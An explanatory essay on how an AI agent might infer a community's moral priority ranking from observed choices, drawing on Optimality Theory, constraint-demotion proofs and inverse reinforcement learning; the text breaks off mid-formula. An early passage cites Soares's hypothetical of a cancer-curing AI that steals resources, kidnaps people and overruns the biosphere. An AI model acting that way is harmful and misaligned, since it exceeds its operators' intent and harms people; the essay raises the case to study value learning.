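# How an artificial agent could learn a community's moral priorities from its decisions

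## The problem: reading priorities from choices

An observer can learn people's moral priorities by watching which rules they follow when their moral rules conflict. Suppose a woman has promised to meet a colleague at noon and passes an injured stranger on the way. If she stops to help and misses the appointment, an onlooker who knows that she normally keeps her word can infer that she puts preventing harm before keeping promises. If she walks on to keep the appointment, the onlooker can infer the opposite. One such inference leaves a lot open, such as where she ranks honesty, but people resolve conflicts like this all the time, and the inferences add up. Researchers in linguistics, machine learning and moral psychology have each worked on part of the larger question of whether an artificial agent could make enough of these inferences to work out the order of priority that a whole community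 follows.

A *moral constraint* is a rule, such as "do not deceive", that counts against an action but that a person may break when a more important rule requires it. A *ranking* orders constraints strictly by priority, so a higher constraint always beats any number of lower ones. (A *weighting* instead gives each constraint a number, so several small breaches can outweigh a large one.) Given a ranking, the *optimal* action is the available one that does best on the highest-ranked constraint on which the options differ. All other available actions are *non-optimal*. The woman who breaks her promise by stopping for the stranger acts optimally under a ranking that puts harm above promises, but non-optimally under the reverse ranking. Calling an action optimal does not imply that the ranking is a good one.

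If an AI system could learn a community's priorities from its choices, nobody would have to write down their order. *Value learning* is the task of having an AI system acquire human values from evidence, instead of having programmers write them in by hand. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, explained why writing them in by hand tends to go wrong. Soares imagines a superintelligent system with the task of curing cancer without harming the patient. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources, kidnapping people to experiment on, or building robotic laboratories until they crowd out the biosphere. The programmers wanted none of this, but they could hardly have listed everything they didn't want.

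More intelligence doesn't fix this by itself. Soares compares the system to human beings, who can fully understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction without concluding that contraception is abhorrent. A system could likewise understand what its operators meant and have no inclination to do it. Similarly, an agent that has recovered a community's moral priorities has an accurate description of them, but getting it to act on them is a separate problem.

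Soares also points out that operators have poor insight into their own goals, which is one reason to watch what people do instead of asking them. But people's actions may not reflect what they want, as IEAI (2026), the AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, notes in a brief on how developers use preferences to train models.

Most existing work on value learning does not use rankings of rules. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the dominant approach defines values as preferences, sometimes under the name of "reward" or "utility". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most never define values and use "preferences" instead, at the risk of reducing complex and culturally situated ideas to binary choices. In this tradition, an agent often learns a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each situation or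 action, and then tries to maximise that number over time. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In the case of the woman and the stranger, an IRL system looks for numbers that make stopping score higher, while a ranking learner looks for an order of rules.

### Optimality Theory

The ranking approach takes its formal tools from Optimality Theory, a theory of grammar that the linguist Prince and the cognitive scientist Smolensky first presented in 1991. Earlier theories of grammar mostly used rules that a correct form may never break. In Optimality Theory, correct forms constantly break constraints. All languages share the same constraints and differ only in how they rank them.

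*Optimal religion* (Biró, 2011) gives an example from word stress. Hungarian puts the main stress on the first syllable, Uzbek on the last, and Polish on the second-to-last. Suppose all three languages share three constraints: stress the word as early as possible (Early), stress it as late as possible (Late), and do not stress the final syllable (Non-final). A four-syllable word has four possible stress positions, and a table can record how many times each one violates each constraint.

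| Stressed syllable | Early | Late | Non-final |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The constraints apply in order of rank. Each one keeps only the remaining options that violate it least, until a single option, the winner, is left. With the order Non-final, Late, Early, the first step eliminates the fourth syllable. Of the remaining three, the third syllable violates Late least, so it wins even though it violates Late once and Early twice. This is the Polish pattern. With the same table, ranking Early highest gives the Hungarian pattern, and ranking Late highest gives the Uzbek one.

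Three constraints allow six rankings, and none of them produces stress on the second syllable. Biró reports that few languages regularly stress that syllable, which counts in favour of the analysis, because a theory of shared constraints gets its content partly from the patterns it excludes. A moral version would also exclude some choices. Someone who leaves the stranger lying there and misses the appointment breaks both rules when either alternative would have broken only one, so no ranking of the two rules makes that choice optimal.

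The strictness of the order is a substantial assumption. *Constraint Conjunction versus Grounded Constraint Subhierarchies in Optimality Theory* states that if A outranks B and C, an option that violates A can never beat one that satisfies A, no matter how often the second option violates B and C. Prince and Smolensky call this "a narrow mechanism" and defend it as meeting the basic requirements of a theory of human language. That defence doesn't automatically apply to morals. If preventing harm strictly outranks keeping promises, then preventing one bruised shin justifies breaking a thousand promises, and many people would refuse to follow the ranking that far.

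The other assumption, that everyone shares the same constraints, simplifies the learner's task because the learner starts with the list and only has to find the order. The number of possible orders can still be large, since four constraints allow 24 and ten allow more than three and a half million. Whether people do share a set of moral constraints is an empirical question, and the linguistic theory gives no evidence either way.

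### From grammar to conflicting duties

In *Optimality Theory and ethical decision making*, Steve and Mónica Parker (2004) applied this framework to Christian ethics. Their example is a Christian woman whose unbelieving husband tells her not to go to church. Christians are supposed to have fellowship with other believers, and according to the teaching the Parkers work from, Christian wives are supposed to submit to their husbands. Whatever she does, she breaks a rule, so if every broken rule were a sin, she could not avoid sinning. The Parkers conclude that disobedience is necessary but not sufficient for sin, which they define as "choosing a biblically non-optimal course of behavior".

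Both parts of that conclusion follow from the definition. A non-optimal action loses to some rival, and it can lose only by doing worse on some constraint, so it must violate at least one. Every sin therefore involves disobedience. But a winner can also violate constraints, as the Polish stress pattern does, so disobedience isn't enough to make an action a sin.

The definition also guarantees that any choice among a fixed handful of actions includes a sinless option, because at least one action always comes out best. Some people will find this too comfortable. Vaernesbranden (2022), in *Optimality theory*, a later attempt to use the theory in a church dispute, quotes the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that "every choice may entail an irreparable loss". The two positions are partly compatible, since a winning action's violation stays in the table, but the theory attaches no guilt or regret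 to it.

Vaernesbranden examines the dispute over the ordination of women in the Lutheran Church of Australia and New Zealand, using Lutheran principles such as reliance on scripture alone and on grace alone as the constraints. Church members who hold the same principles can reach opposite decisions if they order them differently. Vaernesbranden offers this analysis to help the two sides understand each other, not to settle who is right. Jones (2011), in *Linguistic grammar and moral grammar*, an anthropological treatment of kinship, suggests that reordering constraints may also explain how marriage rules vary between societies.

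Parker and Parker leave open how anyone arrives at the ranking. They take theirs from scripture, not from watching what Christians do. A reader who ranks the woman's two duties in the reverse order gets the opposite answer, and the method cannot be used to find out which order a given congregation follows in practice.

The same gap appears in a better-known set of ranked rules. Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, first stated in full in a 1942 story (Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, *Laws of Robotics*), require a robot to avoid harm to humans, obey orders, and protect its own existence, in that order of priority. *Frog Leaps and Human Noises* (Giannakoulopoulos, 2001) goes through a teaching example that treats the laws as ranked constraints. A man orders his robot to kill his wife. Killing her would violate the first law, killing the man would violate the first and second, and destroying itself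 would violate the second and third. The robot refuses the order, which violates only the second.

Giannakoulopoulos has two objections to the example, and both also apply to Parker and Parker. First, the ranking comes from outside (Asimov supplied it), so the model can't be a general account of how agents reach decisions. Second, nobody has explained where the list of options comes from, or why calling the police is not on it.

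Biró comes closer to what a learner would have to do, using a restaurant example to infer a ranking of constraints from behaviour. The constraints are not to die, not to eat what one's culture forbids, not to go hungry, and not to eat what one dislikes. Biró supposes that an average European would eat dog if the only alternative were death, which puts survival above the cultural prohibition, but would go hungry rather than eat dog in ordinary circumstances, which puts the prohibition above hunger. A martyr who would die before eating forbidden food ranks the first two constraints in the opposite order. Biró relies on common knowledge rather than observations of diners, but the logic is still useful. Chicken violates none of the four constraints, so it wins under every ranking, and a person's choice reveals something about their priorities only when chicken is unavailable.

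Biró also objects that Parker and Parker's constraints are "too ad hoc and too specific to a certain culture" to belong to any universal ethical grammar. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Biró's own example, because different cultures forbid different foods. One repair that Biró considers is to treat the general idea of a forbidden food as universal and let each culture specify which foods are forbidden. Another is to give everyone a separate constraint against eating each kind of food and let cultures rank those constraints differently. Under the second repair, a taboo is a constraint that all members of a group rank high, and an observer could discover it from their choices without knowing about it beforehand.

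### Four constraints and four choices

A small example makes the learner's task concrete. It has four constraints:

- No-harm: do not cause harm, or allow harm that you could prevent.
- No-deceit: do not deceive anyone.
- Keep-promises: do what you have promised to do.
- Obey: follow the orders of those with authority over you.

An observer sees members of one community make four choices. The woman with the noon appointment stops for the injured stranger. A man lies to a violent pursuer about where the victim is hiding. A shop assistant who promised a colleague to keep quiet about a harmless product defect breaks the promise when keeping it would mean deceiving a customer. An employee refuses a manager's order to tell a client something false. In the table, a cross marks a violation, and the columns are not ordered by importance.

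| Situation | Action | No-harm | No-deceit | Keep-promises | Obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured stranger | Help, and miss the appointment (chosen) | | | × | |
| | Walk on, and keep the appointment | × | | | |
| Violent pursuer | Lie about the hiding place (chosen) | | × | | |
| | Tell the truth | × | | | |
| Secret defect | Tell the customer (chosen) | | | × | |
| | Deceive the customer | | × | | |
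| Order to deceive | Refuse (chosen) | | | | × |
| | Carry out the order | | × | | |

Every action in the table violates something, so each of the four choices is informative, unlike ordering chicken. A ranking fits the evidence if it makes the chosen action the winner in all four situations. A ranking with Obey at the top would fail on the last one, because it predicts that the employee would carry out the order. Linguists find a ranking that fits by using a procedure called constraint demotion, which moves a constraint that the observed choice violated below one that the rejected option would have violated.

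A real observer would have messier data than this table. The table lists the rejected action alongside the chosen one, but an onlooker sees only what people did. It also allows just two options per situation, and Giannakoulopoulos's point about the police applies here too. If the man could have kept the victim safe by shutting the door on the pursuer without a word, then his lie was non-optimal under every ranking and is poor evidence for any of them.

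Suppose an artificial agent observes a community's choices and will later have to make its own. Whether it can recover the community's ranking of moral priorities depends partly on whether some procedure can infer a ranking from choices in a reasonable time, and partly on whether people happen to face the conflicts that would distinguish one ranking from another.

Choices made in one community are evidence about that community's priorities, so an agent that had watched only Biró's martyrs would presumably learn to rank the food laws above staying alive. Would an agent learn only the values of the society it observed, or could it come to hold priorities that the society lacks, or judge some of the society's priorities to be mistaken?

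Sooner or later the agent will do something that people judge to be wrong, such as revealing a secret that everyone around it thinks it should have kept. How they can correct it depends on the cause. The agent may have the wrong ranking, lack a constraint that people take for granted, or have overlooked an option that any of them would have seen. Moving Keep-promises up the order would help only if the ranking was wrong.

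## Proofs that a ranking can be learned from choices

When the woman with the noon appointment stops for the injured stranger, she also rejects walking on. If stopping was optimal under her ranking, every other action open to her must have been worse. A learner that knows what those other actions were can draw a conclusion from each of them, even though nobody has told it that walking on would have been wrong. Linguists call this kind of evidence *implicit negative evidence*.

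In *Learnability in optimality theory* (1998), the linguist Bruce Tesar and Smolensky, one of the two founders of Optimality Theory, showed how to build a ranking from such evidence. Their book of the same title (2000) explains the method at length, with proofs. They call the observed choice the *winner* and each rejected option a *loser*. The central principle is that the constraints a loser violates must outrank the constraints the winner violates, or the loser would have won.

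Both options may violate several constraints, including some of the same ones, so the principle applies only to the violations that remain after shared ones are canceled one for one. Every constraint that the winner still violates must rank below at least one constraint that the loser still violates.

The stress on one four-syllable Polish word is enough to rank the constraints Early, Late and Non-final. The stress falls on the third syllable, which violates Early twice and Late once. Stress on the first syllable would violate Late three times. One Late violation cancels, leaving the winner with two Early violations and the loser with two Late violations, so Late must outrank Early. Stress on the fourth syllable would violate Early three times and Non-final once. Two Early violations cancel, leaving the winner with one Late violation and the loser with one each of Early and Non-final, so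 Early or Non-final must outrank Late. Early can't, because Late outranks it, so Non-final must.

### Constraint demotion

The "or" in that last comparison makes learning harder, and the same problem arises with moral choices. Suppose an employee refuses an order to tell a client a lie that would also have cost the client money. Obeying would have violated both No-deceit and No-harm, so the refusal shows that at least one of them outranks Obey, but not which one. A learner that responded by moving constraints up would have to guess which to move. Obey has to move below something in either case, so Tesar and Smolensky's method only moves constraints down.

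The learner keeps the constraints in layers, and constraints in the same layer are tied. For each pair of a winner and a loser, it does the following:

1. Cancel the violations that the two options share.
2. Find the highest-placed constraint that the loser still violates.
3. Take each constraint that the winner still violates. If it isn't already below the constraint found in step 2, move it to the layer just below that one.

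Each of the four choices from the earlier example (the injured stranger, the violent pursuer, the secret defect and the order to deceive) has two options, so each gives one comparison. The learner starts with all four constraints tied. In the table, > separates a higher layer from a lower one, and the last column gives the number of strict rankings that fit all the choices seen so far.

| Latest observation | Layers after it | Rankings that fit |
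|---|---|---|
| None | No-harm, No-deceit, Keep-promises, Obey | 24 |
| Injured stranger | No-harm, No-deceit, Obey > Keep-promises | 12 |
| Violent pursuer | No-harm, Obey > No-deceit, Keep-promises | 8 |
| Secret defect | No-harm, Obey > No-deceit > Keep-promises | 4 |
| Order to deceive | No-harm > No-deceit > Keep-promises, Obey | 2 |

The woman broke her promise to avoid violating No-harm, so Keep-promises drops below No-harm. The man lied to the pursuer, so No-deceit drops to the same layer as Keep-promises. The shop assistant broke a promise to avoid deceiving a customer, so Keep-promises drops again, below No-deceit. The employee refused to deceive a client, so Obey drops from the top layer to the bottom one.

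Two rankings remain, and they differ only in whether promises come before orders. No one in the example had to choose between breaking a promise and disobeying an order, so the learner cannot rule out either ranking from these four choices.

If the learner meets the same choices in reverse, it arrives at the same layers but makes five changes instead of four. Its first pass ends with No-harm on top and the other three constraints tied beneath it, because lowering No-deceit puts it back level with the two constraints it had just been ranked above. The learner then has to go over the choices about the order to deceive and the secret defect again.

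### How many observations it takes

In their book, Tesar and Smolensky prove an upper limit on the number of such changes. A comparison is informative if it makes the learner move a constraint. If all N constraints start in the top layer and the choices all come from one strict ranking, the learner needs at most N(N − 1)/2 informative comparisons to reach layers that account for all the data. For four constraints, the limit is six. If the learner starts from another arrangement, such as a ranking learned elsewhere, the limit doubles to N(N − 1).

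Each informative comparison lowers at least one constraint by at least one layer. No constraint drops below its correct layer, because the learner places a lowered constraint just beneath the highest constraint that the loser violates, and the correct arrangement puts it at least that far down. So the number of changes can't exceed the total number of layers the constraints have to move down. That total is greatest when the correct arrangement has one constraint per layer. The top constraint then stays in place, the next moves down one layer, the next two, and so on up to N − 1, for a total of N(N − 1)/2.

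A learner that tried whole rankings one by one could have to go through all N! of them. With 20 constraints, that means about 2.4 billion billion rankings, compared with 190 informative comparisons. Learning from comparisons is more efficient because the ranking is strict. Each comparison gives direct evidence about which constraint ranks above which, so the learner can correct one part of the order without testing every arrangement of the rest.

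We cannot tell from the limit how long the learner must wait for an informative comparison. The learner could go for years without seeing anyone in the community have to choose between keeping a promise and obeying an order.

### What the layers add to the evidence

The middle rows of the table show that the method can rank two priorities before it has observed a choice between them, which is a drawback. After the first observation, the layers place Keep-promises below Obey, although the woman's choice had nothing to do with orders. Twelve rankings fit her choice, and only six agree with the layers. An agent that acted on the layers at that point would break a promise whenever someone in authority told it to, without having seen anyone do so.

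*On sets of OT rankings* (Yanovich 2011) calls this *overcommitment* and shows that it affects any method that outputs a single set of layers. In the worked example the surplus has disappeared by the fourth observation, but more data won't always remove it. If the learner's only observation is the employee's refusal to tell a lie that would also have cost the client money, 16 of the 24 rankings fit, those in which at least one of No-deceit and No-harm ranks above Obey. Demotion moves Obey to the bottom, which leaves only six. If every later refusal has the same structure, the learner keeps those six however many refusals it sees.

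Prince (2017), in *Representing OT Grammars*, argues that a grammar consists of all the rankings that produce the same results, so linguists should not treat any single ranking as the grammar of a language. A learner can accordingly store the comparisons themselves and work out the layers again whenever new comparisons arrive. Yanovich goes further and gives a way to compute every ranking compatible with the data. Either approach would let an agent distinguish priorities that people have shown it from those the method filled in. This distinction hardly matters to a linguist who only wants a grammar that generates the right words, but it matters more for an agent that will later face conflicts nobody has shown it.

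### Learning only from mistakes

The procedure so far needs a list of losers. In grammar that list is often infinite, and for moral choices it is at best long, so the learner needs a way to pick the losers worth comparing. In 1995 Tesar proposed an *error-driven* version, in which the learner looks at the situation, predicts a choice from its current layers, and sees what the person does. The learner changes nothing unless the prediction was wrong, in which case the predicted action serves as the loser and demotion proceeds as before.

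This design is attractive because a wrong prediction shows that the layers need work. But the original version had a flaw that went unnoticed for years. To make a prediction, the learner has to handle ties, and Tesar had it add up the violations of all the constraints in a layer as if they were a single constraint. In the example of the employee who refuses a lie that would cost the client money, a learner that has ranked nothing yet counts one violation for refusing and two for lying, so it predicts a refusal. The prediction is right, so the learner learns nothing, however many times it sees the case. Yet its layers still allow a ranking with Obey at the top, under which the employee would have lied.

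In *Some Correct Error-driven Versions of the Constraint Demotion Algorithm*, Boersma (2008) found that such failures are the norm. Boersma randomly generated a million artificial languages, each with two to 20 constraints and derived from a strict ranking, so a correct answer always existed. For just 31% of these languages, the original error-driven learner ended with layers that allowed only correct rankings.

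Putting the tied constraints in a random order for each prediction fixes this problem. Sooner or later the unranked learner will put Obey first, predict that the employee will lie, see the refusal, and move Obey down. Boersma proved that this version reaches a correct result with probability one, provided that every informative kind of situation keeps turning up. In a further million simulated languages, half of the learners needed no more than 41 observations, 99% needed no more than 283, and the slowest needed 1,435, counting observations from which they learned nothing. These results show that the method is fast when the evidence is available. The figures can't be carried over to moral life, though, because the languages were random and every kind of situation was equally likely, whereas some moral conflicts are rare.

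### When choices contradict each other

All of these results assume that the data come from a single ranking. Suppose the learner has finished the four-choice example and ranked No-harm above No-deceit, and No-deceit above both Keep-promises and Obey. It then sees a second employee obey an order to deceive a client.

This employee violated No-deceit to avoid violating Obey, so No-deceit drops below Obey and also below Keep-promises, which shares Obey's layer. The learner now expects shop assistants to deceive customers in order to keep a promise, although that is not what it saw. When it sees the secret defect case again, it moves Keep-promises below No-deceit. When it sees the first employee again, it moves Obey below No-deceit too, which restores the original order. The second employee's choice will upset that order again, so if both kinds of employee keep appearing, the learner never settles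 on a ranking.

The damage also spreads. The contradictory choice was about obedience, but for a while it gave the learner wrong expectations about promises. Boersma and Hayes (2000), in *Empirical Tests of the Gradual Learning Algorithm*, observed the same effect on a larger scale with Ilokano, a language of the northern Philippines. They simplified the language so that each word had only one correct form, then gave error-driven demotion a single incorrect form. The learner changed its ranking to fit the error, which produced more wrong forms. Repairing those produced others, so a single error could make the learner rebuild much of its ranking from scratch.

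One response is to detect the contradiction and stop, as *recursive constraint demotion* does. It processes all the comparisons together and builds the layers from the top. It places in the first layer every constraint that no winner violates (after cancellation), sets aside the comparisons that those constraints explain, and repeats the process with the rest. With the five choices above, No-harm goes into the top layer and explains the choices involving the stranger and the pursuer. In the three choices left, the shop assistant violated Keep-promises, the first employee violated Obey, and the second violated No-deceit. Each of the three remaining constraints is violated by a winner, so the procedure halts. Prince points out that such a halt proves that no ranking fits the data.

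That is useful to know, but the procedure doesn't identify which choice is at fault. It leaves Keep-promises unranked along with the other two, even though nobody has contradicted the shop assistant. It also can't distinguish between a mistake by the second employee, a real disagreement within the community, and a difference between the two orders that the constraints don't capture.

The other response is to give each observation less influence. Boersma had designed a *gradual learning algorithm* in which every constraint has a numerical value, starting at the same number for all of them, say 100. Before each prediction, the learner adds a small random amount to each value (drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2) and sorts the constraints by the results, which gives it a strict ranking for that one prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the learner lowers the constraints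 that the observed choice violates by a small step and raises those that the predicted choice violates by the same step. As in demotion, it first cancels the violations that the two choices share.

Constraints that are far apart on the scale practically never change places, but those that are close together sometimes do. For example, a constraint with a value of 87.7 ranks above one with a value of 83.1 about 95% of the time. The numbers only determine the order of the constraints and don't act as weights, so within any one prediction a higher constraint still takes priority over any number of lower ones.

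Boersma and Hayes compared the two methods on real Ilokano, where speakers accept two or three forms of some words. The all-at-once version of demotion placed nine of the 18 constraints and then stopped because the variants contradicted each other. The versions that take one observation at a time "vacillate eternally". The gradual learner produced the variants at close to their actual rates. In one typical run, it produced two forms 52% and 48% of the time, when each made up half of the data. They then returned to the simplified language and made 1% of the data incorrect. The gradual learner's error rate settled at about 1%, compared with an average of 2.6% for error-driven demotion. About a sixth of the time, there was at least one correct form that the demotion learner could not produce.

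In gaining this tolerance, the gradual learner loses the guarantee that it will find a correct ranking. Boersma reports that it reached one in 99.5% of the random languages, but other researchers have found cases where it fails.

The gradual learner matches the frequencies of the choices it observes. If one employee in ten carries out orders to deceive, it will place No-deceit about 3.6 points above Obey and predict obedience one time in ten. That is an accurate forecast of what employees do, but it may be wrong about the community's priorities. The one in ten may have been frightened of losing a job and ashamed afterwards, and the people around them may regard what they did as a failure to live by the ranking. Boersma and Hayes knew which forms in the Ilokano test were mistakes because they had put them there, but a learner watching a community isn't told which decisions are mistakes.

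### Finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices

If no ranking fits every choice, an agent can look for the one that contradicts the fewest. Computer scientists have studied this problem for *lexicographic* orders, which work like the order of words in a dictionary, where the first letter that differs decides which word comes first. *Optimality Theory as a Family of Cumulative Logics* (Besnard, Fanselow and Schaub, 2003) showed that choosing by ranked constraints amounts to a lexicographic comparison, since the highest constraint on which two options differ decides which is better. Results about learning lexicographic orders therefore apply to rankings.

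Schmitt and Martignon (*On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, 2006) were interested in how people make quick judgments, such as which of two German cities is larger. A person might check one cue at a time (whether the city has a team in the national soccer league, whether it is a state capital) and decide by the first cue on which the cities differ. The task is to find the order of cues that gets the fewest answers wrong on a list of comparisons with known answers.

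They proved that this task is *NP-complete*, so no method can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The result holds even when each comparison sets one cue against one other, as every choice in the worked example does. Each choice can be drawn as an arrow from the constraint that the person upheld to the one that the person broke. If the arrows form no loops, some ranking fits all the choices and is easy to find. Otherwise, the learner has to find the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every loop, which is hard because, when many loops overlap, removing one arrow affects which others still need to go.

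Even a nearly best order is hard to find in general. Schmitt and Martignon also proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method is guaranteed to stay within any fixed multiple of the smallest possible number of errors. They offered a *greedy* method, which puts first the cue that gets the fewest comparisons wrong, discards the comparisons that this cue decides, and repeats. The greedy method finds a perfect order if one exists. Otherwise it makes at most n times as many errors as the best order, where n is the number of cues.

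The method can go wrong on the five choices. It ranks No-harm first because No-harm contradicts none of them. Each of the other three constraints would then contradict exactly one of the remaining choices, so the method has to pick one arbitrarily. If it picks No-deceit, the final ranking contradicts only the second employee, and no ranking makes fewer errors. If it picks Keep-promises, the final ranking makes two errors, because it contradicts the shop assistant and one of the two employees.

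Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli (2019), in *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference*, later found better guarantees for a special case in which all the options have the same number of features. The problem is still hard to solve exactly in this case, but it can be approximated quickly. Their method predicted people's choices among tablet computers substantially better than a greedy method did. It isn't clear how far these guarantees extend to moral choices, because every tablet has one brand, one price and one screen size, whereas one way out of a moral dilemma may break three rules and another only one.

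The hardness results concern long lists of constraints. With four constraints, a learner can try all 24 rankings, and with 20 it can still find the best ranking exactly. The errors a constraint causes depend on which constraints rank above it but not on their order, so the learner can work through roughly one million sets of higher constraints instead of billions of billions of rankings. Computing time is probably not the main obstacle if a community's morality can be described by a few dozen general rules, but it may be if thousands of specific rules are needed.

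Neither case requires much data. Schmitt and Martignon showed that the number of randomly drawn comparisons needed to get close to the best order grows only in proportion to the number of cues. This assumes the learner will later face the same mix of situations it learned from.

### What the proofs assume

The convergence proofs assume that the learner already knows the constraints. If the learner in the example had no notion of deceit, the shop assistant would appear to have broken a promise for no reason. That choice would look non-optimal under every ranking of the other three constraints, so the learner could detect that something was wrong. But a missing constraint can also go unnoticed. Without No-deceit, the man who lied to the pursuer would appear to have broken no rule, so his choice would fit any ranking.

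The learner must also know which options each person had. In Optimality Theory the grammar generates the options, but nothing comparable lists the options open to a person making a moral decision, and an observer may be wrong about which ones the person noticed.

The learner also has to know which constraints each option violates, and how many times. When Boersma and Hayes replaced the violations in their data with random numbers, the gradual learner could no longer learn the pattern, even after long exposure. Language learners face a version of this problem because they hear the sounds of a word but not its underlying structure. In Tesar and Smolensky's approach, the learner uses its current ranking to interpret what it hears, uses that interpretation to improve the ranking, and repeats. They tested this larger procedure by computer simulation. The limit of N(N − 1)/2 covers only the part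 in which the learner already has the correct interpretation. A moral learner would face a similar problem in deciding whether the shop assistant's silence counted as deceiving the customer or merely as saying nothing.

Finally, the proofs require that all the choices come from one strict ranking. Tesar and Smolensky state in their book that their formal results depend on this and don't cover a target in which two constraints are tied. A community whose members rank honesty and obedience differently doesn't meet the condition, even if each member is consistent. A person for whom several small wrongs can outweigh a large one, as they can when priorities are weighted rather than ranked, doesn't meet it either. There is some evidence against strict ranking even in linguistics, where the theory began. Breiss, a linguist at the University of California, Los Angeles, taught people artificial languages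 and found that they consistently let violations add up.

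## Rankings, weights and reward functions compared

A weighting can describe the choices of a person who lets several small wrongs outweigh a large one. Suppose a lie has a weight of 2 and a broken promise a weight of 1, and an action's total is the sum of the weights of its violations. One lie is then worse than one broken promise, as bad as two, and less bad than three. Under a ranking that puts No-deceit above Keep-promises, one lie is worse than any number of broken promises.

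Optimality Theory, which ranks constraints, grew out of Harmonic Grammar, an earlier linguistic theory that gives each constraint a numerical weight. Pater (2009), in *Weighted Constraints in Generative Linguistics*, examined when the two theories give different results. If avoiding one violation always means committing one violation of another constraint, both theories lead to the same choice. Their results can differ only when the exchange is uneven, as when one lie would prevent three broken promises.

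In each of the four choices in the worked example, the community accepts one violation of one rule to avoid one violation of another. Weights of 3 for No-harm, 2 for No-deceit and 1 each for Keep-promises and Obey therefore explain the choices as well as the ranking does. An agent could not learn from more choices of the same four kinds whether the community ranks its rules or weighs them.

An employee who refuses an order to tell a lie that would also cost the client money breaks one norm, Obey, to keep two, No-deceit and No-harm. A ranking learner infers that No-deceit or No-harm outranks Obey. A weighting learner infers only that the two together outweigh Obey. If No-deceit and No-harm each weigh 2 and Obey weighs 3, the employee refuses this lie but would tell a harmless one if ordered to.

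Prince and Smolensky preferred ranks partly because they feared that numbers would let a theory describe almost any pattern. Pater replies that ranks aren't inherently more restrictive, because ranked and weighted theories may need different constraints to describe the same facts. In the moral example, someone who insists on ranks can still say that three broken promises are worse than a lie by adding a constraint against breaking three promises at once and placing it above No-deceit. This keeps the ranking strict, but every such exception requires another constraint.

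### Imitating a ranking with weights

If no option can violate any constraint more than nine times, weights of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 reproduce a ranking of four constraints exactly. The violation counts work like the digits of a decimal number. An option that violates each of the lower three constraints nine times has a total of 999, which is less than the 1,000 for a single violation of the top one. In general, if no option can violate any constraint more than k times, each weight need only be k + 1 times the next one down.

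Without such a limit, no set of weights can reproduce a strict ranking. If a lie weighs 1,000 and a broken promise weighs 1, then 1,001 broken promises outweigh the lie, and raising the lie's weight only raises the number of broken promises needed to outweigh it. This hardly matters for one person's everyday choices, since few people can break a thousand promises at once, but it matters more for an agent that sets a policy for millions of customers.

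Weights also fail to reproduce a ranking when violations come in continuous amounts. Under a ranking with No-harm on top, the option with less harm wins, however small the difference. With a weight of 1,000 on harm, a reduction of one ten-thousandth of a unit is worth only 0.1, so a single kept promise outweighs it. Limiting the total amount of harm doesn't help, because the difference between two options can still be arbitrarily small.

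### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning also produces weights, but it usually starts from sequences of actions instead of single choices. It describes the setting as a *Markov decision process*, which has these parts:

- a set of states the world can be in, and the actions available in them;
- the probability that an action taken in one state leads to each other state;
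- the probabilities of the possible starting states;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less;
- a reward for each state.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has all of these and looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward over time. In IRL, the learner has recordings of an expert instead of the reward. It assumes that the expert's policy is close to the best one for some reward, and searches for such a reward. For the woman with the noon appointment, the states might record the time and the stranger's condition, and the probabilities would include the chance that somebody else stops to help.

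In this setup, the learner knows what each action would lead to, so it can work out what the expert could have done instead. A ranking learner needs this information but often lacks it. Somebody still has to build the model of the world, which is easier for a road network than for a friendship.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) took up the problem because they could drive competently but didn't believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, such as whether the car has just hit another car or which lane it is in. The expert only has to try to maximise this sum, "without necessarily succeeding".

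For any policy, one can add up how much of each feature it can expect to accumulate over time, with later amounts discounted. Abbeel and Ng call these totals the policy's *feature expectations*. Multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results gives the policy's expected reward. So if the learner's totals are close to the expert's, the learner earns nearly as much reward as the expert does, whatever the real weights are. The learner can therefore aim to match the totals without finding out the weights. It proceeds as follows:

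1. Start with an arbitrary policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

A person can then pick a policy from the list, or the learner can mix several policies to get as close as possible to the expert's totals. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

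They tested the method in a simulator in which a car drives on a highway faster than all other traffic. One of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. They described the "nice" style as an order of priority: avoid collisions first, then prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off the road. The method reproduced the style well, with almost no collisions, but the weights behind the learned policy do not reflect a strict order. Collisions had a weight of −0.0767 and driving off the road on the left had −0.0439, so a moment of collision counted less than twice as much as a moment off the road on the left.

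Those weights were good enough because the car could seldom gain much from a collision. If a brief crash would let it avoid a long stretch on the verge, an agent using those weights would choose the crash, and the person who demonstrated the style presumably would not. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers how well the policy performs, not the weights. An agent that stays in the setting where it learned could thus do about as well as a community, by the community's own standards, without knowing what those standards are.

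### Allowing for imperfect experts

Matching totals gets harder when the expert makes mistakes. There may be no single optimal policy with the same totals, and many different mixtures of policies may match them equally well. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's totals, they take the one with the highest *entropy*, which means the one that commits itself to nothing beyond what matching requires. In a world where actions have predictable results, that distribution has a simple form:

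P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Z

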